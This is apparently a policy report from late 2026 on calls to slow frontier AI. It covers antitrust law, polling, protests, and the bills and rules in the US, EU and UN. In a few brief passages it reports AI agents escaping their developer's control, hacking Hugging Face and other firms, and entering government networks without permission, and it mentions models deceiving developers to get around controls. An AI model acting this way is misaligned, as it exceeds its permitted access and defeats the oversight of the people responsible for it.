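A letter of this kind would protect companies less than an exemption would. Companies would know what the Justice Department intends to do, but subscribers and state attorneys general could still sue. An agency also cannot overrule *Professional Engineers*, which one of the Chamber's experts argued may prevent courts and agencies from weighing safety against lost competition at all. Guidance is therefore most useful for shared tests and incident reports, which are probably lawful already, and least useful for a binding pause.

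### European competition law

European law also applies to American companies if their agreement affects competition in the European Union. Article 101 of the EU's main treaty prohibits agreements that restrict competition, and specifically lists those that limit or control "technical development". Companies that break it can be fined up to 10% of their worldwide turnover.

The European Commission has enforced this rule against companies that held back a technology. In 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. Daimler avoided a fine by reporting the cartel.

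Unlike the American per se rule, Article 101 lets companies defend any agreement that meets four conditions. The agreement must improve production or promote technical or economic progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, contain no unnecessary restrictions, and leave substantial competition in place. AI companies could argue that safer systems are a form of progress and that their customers would benefit from avoiding a catastrophe. They would find it harder to prove that no milder measure would work. A limit on the pace of capability research would leave more competition than a complete halt, since companies could still compete on price and on products built with existing models.

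A safety argument therefore has a better chance under European law than under *Professional Engineers*, but the companies have to prove their case and usually have to judge for themselves beforehand whether they can. As in the United States, their legal risk is much lower if a law leaves them no choice but to slow down.

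## How much public support do these calls have?

Public support matters because competing AI companies can lawfully do little together to slow down unless a legislature acts, and legislators care what voters think. In a survey of 2,140 American adults by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, conducted from 24 to 28 September 2026, 64% said AI was developing too fast (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). The margin of error was 2.9 points. Another 27% said the speed was about right and 8% said it was too slow (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

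Most Americans already thought AI was advancing too quickly before the security incidents of 2026. In February, 63% held this view, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), and the figure hardly changed after those incidents and Amodei's call for a slower pace. The larger shift came earlier. In 2023, only 49% thought development was too fast and 30% thought the pace was fine, according to *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*. The share of adults who were more concerned than excited about AI also rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, and it was still 52% in June 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026).

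### "Too fast" does not mean "stop"

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, gave people four options for what American AI companies should do. Of those polled, 47% said the companies should slow down, and 30% said they should stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety could be evaluated. Together, these groups made up more than three-quarters of respondents. Earlier that month, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also reported more support for slowing down than for stopping.

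The Quinnipiac poll's better-known result is that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. But when asked which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to do harm and 33% chose AI agents acting by themselves. Slowing AI development is a less obvious remedy for misuse, because criminals can already do damage with existing models.

Safety rules are much more popular than a halt, even when people are told that the rules would slow development. In the same poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed them down, and 9% opposed it. Gallup found that 80% would keep rules on safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% wanted the fastest possible development. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll in which eight in ten registered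 voters preferred a careful approach and two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China, the usual argument against slowing down. None of these questions specified how much slower development would be or what people might have to give up.

### How the wording changes the answer

The share of Americans who favour stopping ranges from 21% to 67%, depending on how the pollster asks. The highest figure is from Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support*, a survey of 1,509 adults from 30 July to 4 August 2025. Verasight asked about a temporary pause on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks "until stronger regulations are in place". Of those who answered, 67% were in favour, 16% against and 17% not sure. Verasight told respondents that some experts had proposed the pause, but did not mention any argument against it or offer a milder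 option.

Quinnipiac offered milder options, and only 30% chose to stop. The lower figure is more likely due to the extra options than to warmer views of AI. The share of Americans who believe AI does more harm than good rose from 31% to nearly 40% in a year, according to Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*.

On 10 and 11 June 2026, the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for caution, asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between pairs of policies. *The AI Safety Majority* reports that they preferred mandatory safety standards to a ban on more powerful systems by 66% to 21%, but favored a temporary ban over no regulation by 63% to 17%. The poll's margin of error was 4.2 points.

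| Poll | What people could choose instead of stopping | Share who chose to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Verasight, July to August 2025 | Opposing the pause, or "not sure" | 67% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | No regulation | 63% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Three other answers, including slowing down | 30% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Mandatory safety standards | 21% |

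Most Americans would therefore accept a pause, but few would choose it first. Strict government safety standards would probably satisfy many of the people who now tell pollsters they support a pause.

Many adults support both slower development and a pause. In the Future of Life Institute's *Advanced AI Survey Analysis* (2025), nearly three-quarters of adults wanted slow, heavily regulated development, and just under two-thirds wanted an immediate pause until developers prove that advanced AI is safe. More than a third must therefore have agreed with both, although the two policies can't be carried out at the same time. The institute had an interest in the result because it published its call for a ban on superintelligence the same month, but its figure for a pause is close to Verasight's.

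Support also depends on the arguments included in the question. In a 2023 poll by the AI Policy Institute, 72% preferred to slow AI down and 8% to speed it up. Verasight's *More Americans want to slow AI development than speed it up* reports a January 2024 poll in which people were first told that AI could make them richer and that it posed safety risks. The lead for slowing down was smaller, at 47% to 24%, and 29% took neither side.

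### The mood in other countries

Our World in Data compared five surveys in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (November 2026) and found more negative than positive views in each. The size of the gap depends on whether people can give a mixed answer. In the Quinnipiac poll, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, and 34% expected more good than harm. Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* included a mixed option for AI's effect on society, which most Americans chose, while 35% called the effect negative and 10% positive. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 adult citizens in February and March and found that 42% expected AI to harm the country over the next decade, while 17% expected it to help.

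American opinion on AI is a poor guide to opinion elsewhere. Ipsos surveyed 32 countries for *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* and found people in Asia and Latin America more excited about AI, and people in Europe and North America more nervous. This difference is an obstacle to an international agreement, because governments in the more excited countries would face less pressure from their citizens to join.

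### Do people vote on it?

*25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters taken from 29 May to 3 June 2026. While 27% said AI was likely to make humanity extinct, only 6% of all voters put AI among their two most important issues. Because 25% of voters thought extinction likely but didn't list AI, only about 2% both thought it likely and listed AI. So roughly 7% of the voters who thought extinction likely listed AI, hardly more than the 6% of all voters who did.

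They may think the danger is far off, or give pollsters an opinion they don't hold firmly. They may also see nobody to vote for. Labow reports that 39% of adults trust neither party to handle AI well, while 23% trust the Democrats more and 21% the Republicans.

AI has become more important to voters, though. *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (Boudreau, 2026) found that 16% of Americans named it as a policy priority in September 2026, more than twice as many as in December. It still ranked far behind jobs and the cost of living.

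The parties are also moving apart. In 2023, liberals and conservatives were about equally worried that AI might end humanity, at 42% and 45%. The figure for liberals has since risen to 61%, while the figure for conservatives has barely changed, at 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. In the September AP-NORC survey, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. Those are majorities in both parties, but Republican politicians have less reason to fear their own voters on the issue.

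Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. Candidates of both parties had talked about job losses, children's use of chatbots, and electricity bills that they blamed on data centres, according to *The 2026 Midterms and AI* by the law firm WilmerHale. These complaints are about AI that people already encounter, and politicians could act on all of them without slowing frontier development. The AI policy publication Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

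Transformer also found that the AI industry's campaign groups did poorly and pro-safety groups did well. That should worry politicians who counted on the industry's money to protect them. The results are weaker evidence that voters wanted a slowdown, because a group can do well by backing candidates who would have won anyway. Anthropic had also given $20 million to one of the pro-safety groups, so not all of their money came from concerned citizens.

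### Marches and hunger strikes

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in 2023, soon after the letter asking for a six-month pause. The group wants a treaty to stop the training of the most powerful general-purpose systems until developers know how to make them safe and the public has democratic control over them. It lobbies politicians and holds lawful protests. In June 2025 about 60 people staged a mock trial outside Google DeepMind's London office, accusing the company of breaking the safety promises it made in Seoul.

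Stop AI, a smaller group in the San Francisco area, wants a permanent ban and uses civil disobedience. Its members have blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices, and police have arrested several of them. In November 2025 OpenAI told its San Francisco staff to stay indoors after an alleged threat by someone who had been involved with the group. Stop AI said it had cut ties with that person and remained committed to nonviolence.

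In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter, who had protested with Stop AI, went without food for about a month outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco. Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind in London, Trazzi for a week and Sheremet for just over two. Trazzi wanted Demis Hassabis to say that DeepMind would stop developing frontier models if the other leading companies did. Hassabis endorsed a slower pace a year later, but more likely because OpenAI's agents had escaped than because of the hunger strike.

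Trazzi took a similar demand to San Francisco in March 2026, when about 200 people marched past the offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. A few hundred had marched in London weeks earlier. The crowds were tiny for a cause that two-thirds of Americans support in some polls, which fits Jain's finding that people who fear AI seldom make it a priority. But Anthropic made a similar conditional offer in June, so the protesters' demand was not extreme.

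### Data centres next door

Far more people object to AI data centres. Seven in ten American adults oppose having one in their area, and 48% of all adults strongly oppose it, according to *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026). By March 2025, the research project Data Center Watch had counted 142 local groups in 24 states campaigning against data centres.

People who oppose data centres often do so for reasons that have little to do with dangerous AI. In a March 2026 Quinnipiac poll of 1,397 adults, 65% opposed a data centre in their community. Of those opponents, 72% cited electricity costs and 64% cited water use, according to Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction* (2026). PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) also reports growing concern about AI's effect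 on the environment. A company would meet many of these objections if it built its own power plant and used no drinking water, but this wouldn't slow the training of its next model.

Some of the opposition seems to be about AI itself. In the AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), 57% would ban a local data centre if the alternative was to build it with no AI-specific rules, but only 38% would ban it if the alternative included standards. The ban was worded the same way both times, so the offer of standards cut support for the ban by a third.

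Local campaigns against data centres could unintentionally slow AI if enough places refused to host them at once, because developers need somewhere to put their chips. A single refusal is more likely to send the project to another county. These local groups are useful allies for campaigners who want a pause, but they have a different goal and might drop their opposition if their electricity bills fell.

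### What AI researchers want

AI researchers were less keen on slowing AI than the public was, at least in late 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and asked what speed of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future.

| Preferred speed | Share of researchers |
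|---|---|
| Much slower | 5% |
| Somewhat slower | 30% |
| The current speed | 27% |
| Somewhat faster | 23% |
| Much faster | 16% |

In an October 2023 survey, slightly more AI researchers wanted faster progress than slower, 38% against 35%. In Verasight's January 2024 survey, the American public preferred slowing down by about two to one. The questions differed, but probably not by enough to explain so large a gap. Researchers know the technology better, earn their living from it, and expect more good from it. In a Pew survey published in 2025, 56% of AI experts thought AI would have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public.

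Only 15% of the researchers whom Grace and colleagues contacted took part, so the narrow lead for faster progress could reverse if those who didn't answer held modestly different views. The survey of 51 experts, nearly all of whom supported pausing if AI reached a dangerous capability, had a higher response rate, about 55%. But its organisers had picked the experts from AI companies, universities and civil society, and asked about a pause that might never be needed.

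Both surveys are also from 2023, before the security incidents of 2026. Employees of leading AI companies have since signed the petition "Pacing the Frontier", but only those who agreed with it would sign, so it cannot show how many of their colleagues have changed their minds.

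## What have governments done, and has regulation caught up?

Governments have passed binding rules for frontier AI since 2023, but most of these require companies to disclose what they are doing, and none limits how fast they develop AI. As of December 2026, the United States has no federal AI safety law, and the White House is relying on promises from six companies. Three bills in Congress would replace those promises with legal duties, but they would need the signature of President Trump, who has called the companies' warnings "a hoax".

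### From Bletchley to the repeal, 2023 to 2025

Seven months after the pause letter, governments seemed ready to act. On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that required developers to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and to share their safety test results. Two days later 28 countries, including the United States and China, met at Bletchley Park in England and acknowledged that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. OpenAI was openly asking governments to license powerful models, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a review by the Washington think tank CSIS. European negotiators, who had been working on the AI Act since before ChatGPT existed, hurried to add rules for general-purpose models.

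None of these measures delayed a model. The Bletchley declaration contained no limits, and the institutes that Britain and the United States set up to test frontier models depended on the companies for access to them.

Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Six months later, his administration published a plan for faster innovation and less federal scrutiny (Garekar, 2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*). State legislatures then became the main source of new American rules.

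In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. The bill would have required developers to be able to shut such a model down, and would have barred them from releasing one that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. He argued that a law based on size could miss smaller models that were just as dangerous, and could give the public a false sense of security. A year later he signed SB 53, a disclosure law that does not prohibit the release of any model.

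New York's RAISE Act went through a similar change. The legislature passed a version in June 2025 that barred companies from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December, after lawmakers had agreed to replace much of the text with disclosure rules like California's. As in California, the final law kept the reporting duties but not the provision that could have blocked a model's release.

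Some members of Congress put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into the 2025 budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

The European Union now has the strictest binding rules. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to test them, reduce serious risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. In August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to fine these developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover, and to make them restrict or withdraw a model. But the Act regulates what companies put on the European market, and it is less clear how far the rules apply to a model that a company keeps for its own researchers.

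In November 2025 the European Commission also proposed delaying the Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as recruitment, by up to 16 months from August 2026. The proposal left the duties on frontier models in place, so it reflects Europe's worries about its own businesses more than its view of catastrophic risk.

### A voluntary review and a two-week ban

In early June 2026, Trump signed an executive order that lets companies submit new frontier models to federal agencies for testing. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* describes a 30-day review period and early government access to models with advanced hacking abilities. Trump had pulled the order at the last minute a week earlier. His chief of staff and his treasury secretary helped revive it, although David Sacks had tried to stop it.

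Dean Ball, who had worked on the administration's AI plan, called the order a mistake. He thought it laid the groundwork for licensing models and objected to the government classifying the details of a supposedly voluntary system. Another policy analyst, Dave Kasten, thought 30 days was a reasonable compromise but asked what the government would learn about models in use inside a company. Anthropic's staff had used Mythos for about a month before the government knew of it. Kasten's question matters more for a slowdown than Ball's objections, because companies can keep working on the next model during the review.

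That same month, the government went beyond asking and banned Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models for about two weeks, because officials feared that people could get around the models' safeguards against hacking. Garekar notes that the government had to use export control law because no law on AI safety existed. This is the clearest case so far of a government stopping an American frontier model, and officials acted far faster than any legislature would have. But export control law sets no standard for a safe model, so companies can't know in advance what would trigger such a ban. A president can also choose not to use the power.

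Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) published a 269-page draft bill that week called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It would have made frontier developers hire federally licensed auditors to judge whether a company's safety plan was good enough and whether the company was following it. Under SB 315, which Illinois had just passed, auditors check only whether the company follows its plan.

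In exchange, states would have lost the power to regulate the development of AI models for three years. Anton Leicht thought this was a good trade because the federal government would start to build the staff and institutions it lacked, while waiting for a friendlier Congress would waste time. Many AI safety groups opposed the draft because states could not have tightened their rules if the federal ones proved weak. House Democrats also did not want to give Republicans a success before the midterms, and the draft did not advance. Leicht's opponents got a friendlier Congress, and the bills now on offer are stronger, but six months later there is still no federal law.

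### September: the lawmakers' letter and Trump's answer

On 3 September the lead sponsors of the California, New York and Illinois laws asked the AI laboratories to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" with one another that outsiders could verify. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026) wrote that coordinated pacing was probably the only thing that could prevent a catastrophe, because AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act.

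These legislators have the best record of passing frontier AI laws in the United States, so their doubt about legislation deserves attention. But they did not threaten a penalty for companies that ignored them, and the agreement they wanted could have broken antitrust law.

Trump rejected a slowdown on 13 September, the day after Amodei published his essay. According to NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026), he wanted to keep the American lead over China, and he said that "negative forces" were raising things that would not happen. But he also said that "we can put guardrails". House Speaker Mike Johnson also opposed a moratorium because of China, and wanted the companies to lead in making AI safer.

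Over the next two days, Trump dismissed the warnings. He told Nvidia's Jensen Huang, in a phone call broadcast live at a conference, that they were a hoax, and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "strong and smart" president. He also asked when business leaders had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. But leaders who ask for such rules are probably worried about something, which weakens his case for dismissing the warnings.

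ABC News' *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing* (2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance compared the companies' request to a "Trojan horse", which made the suspicion about their motives more plausible. A company may welcome a rule that burdens its rivals more. Sacks suggested that the companies were instead worried about huge liability claims if their products enabled a serious cyberattack. If he is right, fear of lawsuits is already making companies more careful, which is a reason to strengthen liability but a weak reason to keep developing AI at full speed.

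The China argument is the most serious of these reasons, but the request to slow down came from people running the American side of the race. *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI build most of the frontier models the United States competes with. Trump overruled their leaders on a danger that they, unlike him, can see in their unreleased models.

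Hakeem Jeffries, who led the Democrats in the House, took the opposite side and called for decisive action to "slow down the pace of development", but Congress was in no position to act. House committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, and none had reached a vote of the full House (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In the Senate, John Kennedy was preparing a bill for an AI "kill switch", Josh Hawley had a safety bill and Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence. Senators expected none of the three proposals to advance (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*).

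According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), Senate negotiators were also drafting a bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models and impose a legal duty of care on AI companies. Like the June House draft, it would have overridden state AI laws.

### World leaders at the UN

Foreign governments were more receptive. The UN General Assembly opened its annual debate the following week, and *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) lists what leaders asked for. On 21 September a UN-backed scientific panel warned that existing safeguards were "unravelling", and 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control. The next day, in his farewell address as secretary-general, António Guterres called for the "responsible pacing" of AI. France's Emmanuel Macron and Finland's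 Alexander Stubb pressed for stronger controls. Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

On 23 September, Altman and Amodei briefed the Security Council and asked for common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents. Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, also spoke. OpenAI's agents had hacked his company and others in July.

Twelve years after Musk first suggested international oversight, the head of the UN was using the same word for a slowdown as the AI companies. But most of the 22 countries have little direct control over frontier training, which takes place mainly in the United States and China. Their best means of pressure is restricting access to their markets. Aguirre wants every country to shut out companies that fail basic safety requirements, and the EU's AI Act already makes something like that possible. The declaration on human control did not commit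 its signatories to shutting out such companies.

### The White House accord and the SI Force

On 29 September, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a voluntary accord with the White House. Microsoft and Amazon, which supply much of the computing power for frontier AI, did not sign. An attempt to pass an AI bill failed the same day, so the companies' promises were not backed by statute.

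The accord contained four commitments and no dates. Trump's AI task force, which the government calls the Super Intelligence (SI) Force, supplied the dates on 3 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets them out:

| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
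| 31 December 2026 | Appoint an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish a plan, with dates, for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Bring minimum company standards for those controls into force |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene independent board members to check that it is keeping its promises |

The auditors are the most useful part, because they could tell the public things that only the companies now know. But each company hires its own auditor, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. They are due to start a month before the standards exist, and the companies will write those standards themselves. No company has promised to delay a model if its auditor finds a problem, whereas under the scheme Alaga and Schuett proposed in 2023, such a finding could have stopped work.

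Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the SI Force. One of the vice chairs is Andrew Ferguson of the FTC, who had doubted the companies' sincerity when they asked for an antitrust exemption. The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which gave it 120 days to recommend how the government should handle AI, according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. The deadline is in mid-February 2027.

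The SI Force has also commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's council of science advisers. It will cover threats to infrastructure, biological dangers, and the control of models. Sacks co-chairs the council, so the administration would find it hard to dismiss a warning from it as cover for another agenda. People who know his views would give less weight to a reassuring report.

The United States may already have one mandatory federal AI rule. AiSeek's *Trump Administration Imposes New AI Safety Rules* (2026), an item on a news-summary site, reports that on 9 October the administration began requiring all AI companies to report security incidents and fix their causes, after an Anthropic model entered government networks without permission. The administration had not announced any penalties, so the rule may not make an unwilling company report.

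### Three bills

By early December, Congress had three detailed proposals for frontier AI. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released the draft text of their SAFE AI Act on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. The other two were the MONitor Act from Senator Adam Schiff of California and the FRONTIER Act, which Trahan and Obernolte had introduced in July and Trahan had since rewritten. The comparison below draws mainly on *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

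| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act, revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Commerce Department, through its AI testing centre, CAISI | New regulator in the Commerce Department | New regulator in the Commerce Department |
| Testing | Government evaluators inside the companies, before a model's internal or external use | Independent organisations | Independent organisations |
| Power to block | Commerce Secretary can block a release, and order an emergency halt | Government can refuse approval | Government can block dangerous models |
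| Licensing | No general licence, but models must meet federal safety standards | Every advanced model needs approval before release | None for models, and no binding federal safety standards |
| Limits on pace | CAISI can require them | No direct limit | No direct limit |
| Effect on state law | States may go further | States may go further | States may go further |

The last row shows how quickly opinion in Washington has changed. Congressman Jay Obernolte's office presented the July version of FRONTIER as a uniform national standard that would "prevent a patchwork of state regulations" (*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*). The new version leaves stronger state laws alone, but Obernolte is not a formal sponsor. Of the three bills, only SAFE has a Republican backer, Maloy of Utah, who wants her state to be able to write its own safeguards.

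MONITOR comes closest to the licensing that Musk described to the governors in 2017. But its licence covers only the release of a model, so a company could train a dangerous model and use it internally before applying for one, unless the regulator found another way to intervene.

The July version of FRONTIER went further on that point than its mild reputation suggests. According to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a critical reading on LessWrong, the Commerce Secretary could have suspended a developer's training as well as its releases by emergency order. Developers would also have had to report catastrophic risks from models they used internally, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan. The maximum penalty was $1 million per violation per day, so a company that broke one rule for a year would have owed up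 to $365 million, a modest sum for a business worth a trillion dollars.

SAFE is the only one of the three that deals with speed. Under the bill, CAISI could require companies to set and follow "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or limits on what they put into development. The bounds resemble Amodei's thresholds, and the limits could include the AI Futures Project's cap on capability research. CAISI could also require a set level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would let it ban fully automated AI research. The bill would close much of the gap that Kasten identified in June by having government evaluators test models before internal use. It would also make developers liable when their models did something unintended to third parties, as OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face.

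But the bill would allow but not require CAISI to limit the pace. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, whose secretary the president can fire at will. An administration that thought the danger was a hoax could leave the power unused, while one that took the danger seriously could impose a strict limit without another vote in Congress.

Most of SAFE would also take effect only 18 months after it became law, although the emergency power would start almost immediately. If Trump signed it on 1 March 2027, the main rules would apply from September 2028. If the length of task that the best models can complete, as measured by METR, kept doubling every 129 days, it would grow about 19-fold in that time. Some delay is unavoidable, because CAISI would need to hire evaluators and write standards. A slowdown during those 18 months would let it do this before the models changed greatly, but until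 the main rules applied, SAFE would rely only on the companies' promises and the emergency power.

Congresswoman Sara Jacobs called the bill "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Beyer said the sponsors were still seeking advice on the text, so the powers in the table may change.

### What the new Congress can and cannot do

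The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and every bill that has not passed expires with it, so sponsors will have to reintroduce their bills. Democrats will then control both houses and choose which bills get hearings and votes. Jeffries, who wants to slow development, is in line to become Speaker. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, would normally become its chair. In October she published six principles for governing frontier AI (Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026)).

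Committees under the new Democratic majority can, without Trump, summon AI executives, demand documents and put incidents on the public record. Democrats can also refuse to pass any bill that overrides state laws, which makes the states' position safer than it has been since 2025.

A binding federal limit would be harder to pass. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and then the president's signature. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses, which would require many Republicans, and SAFE currently has the support of only one. Sponsors could attach AI rules to something Trump wants, such as the annual defence bill, but he could demand weaker rules in return. He has also changed his mind before, when he signed the June order a week after pulling it. Another serious incident might sway him more than any argument from Democrats.

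California may act sooner. On 18 November, Newsom published recommendations that the state set safety standards for AI companies, require independent testing both during training and before release, and be able to shut down a dangerous model in an emergency. The state could also cap recursive self-improvement, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026). The recommendations came out of an executive order in which Newsom revived parts of the bill he had vetoed in 2024, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

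These recommendations are not law, and Newsom leaves office in January. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation (Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026)). Charlie Bullock, of the research group LawAI, described the plan as including a ban on recursive self-improvement, but the governor's office describes a power to cap it, which the state might not use. A law that California passes in its ordinary 2027 session would usually take effect on 1 January 2028, eight months before most of SAFE would in the example above. Several leading developers have their headquarters in California, so a state cap would apply to much of frontier AI development if it survived a court challenge.

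### What binds today

| What people asked for | Who asked | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Government insight into what AI companies are doing | Musk, 2017 | Binding in California and the EU, and in New York from 1 January 2027 |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | Future of Life Institute, 2023 | Binding in the EU, mostly voluntary in the United States |
| Outside audits | Future of Life Institute, 2023 | In Illinois law, but voluntary under the White House accord |
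| Special liability for harm from AI | Future of Life Institute, 2023 | No US federal law, though new EU product liability rules cover software from 9 December 2026 |
| Power to block a release | Amodei, June 2026 | The EU can restrict or withdraw a model, while the US has improvised with export controls |
| A regulator's permission to train a frontier model | Musk, 2017, in outline | Missing |
| A halt to the largest training runs | Future of Life Institute, 2023 | Missing |
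| A legal limit on the pace of development | Amodei, November 2026 | Missing, though SAFE would allow one |
| A ban on superintelligence | Future of Life Institute, 2025 | Missing |

Regulators have gained most of the insight that Musk asked for in his milder answer to the governors, but very little of the power to say "slow down" that he asked for first. The binding rules mostly cover companies' paperwork and the models they sell. China also regulates products more than training. It requires companies to register public chatbots before launch and mainly checks their content.

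None of these laws limits how fast a company may make its models more capable. Some probably slow development slightly, because testing takes time and a company that fears a fine may test for longer. American export controls on advanced chips hold back AI development more than any other law, but they are meant to keep China behind and don't limit how fast American companies develop AI.

The escape of OpenAI's agents in July is a good test of whether regulation has caught up. Rules for products on the market did not cover it. California's SB 53 does cover some events inside a company, but it counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if someone is killed or injured, and the agents hurt nobody. OpenAI would have had to report the escape only if it fit another category, such as a model deceiving its developer to get around its controls and thereby showing a materially greater risk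 of catastrophe. Even then, OpenAI would have had 15 days to file its report and could have continued training in the meantime.
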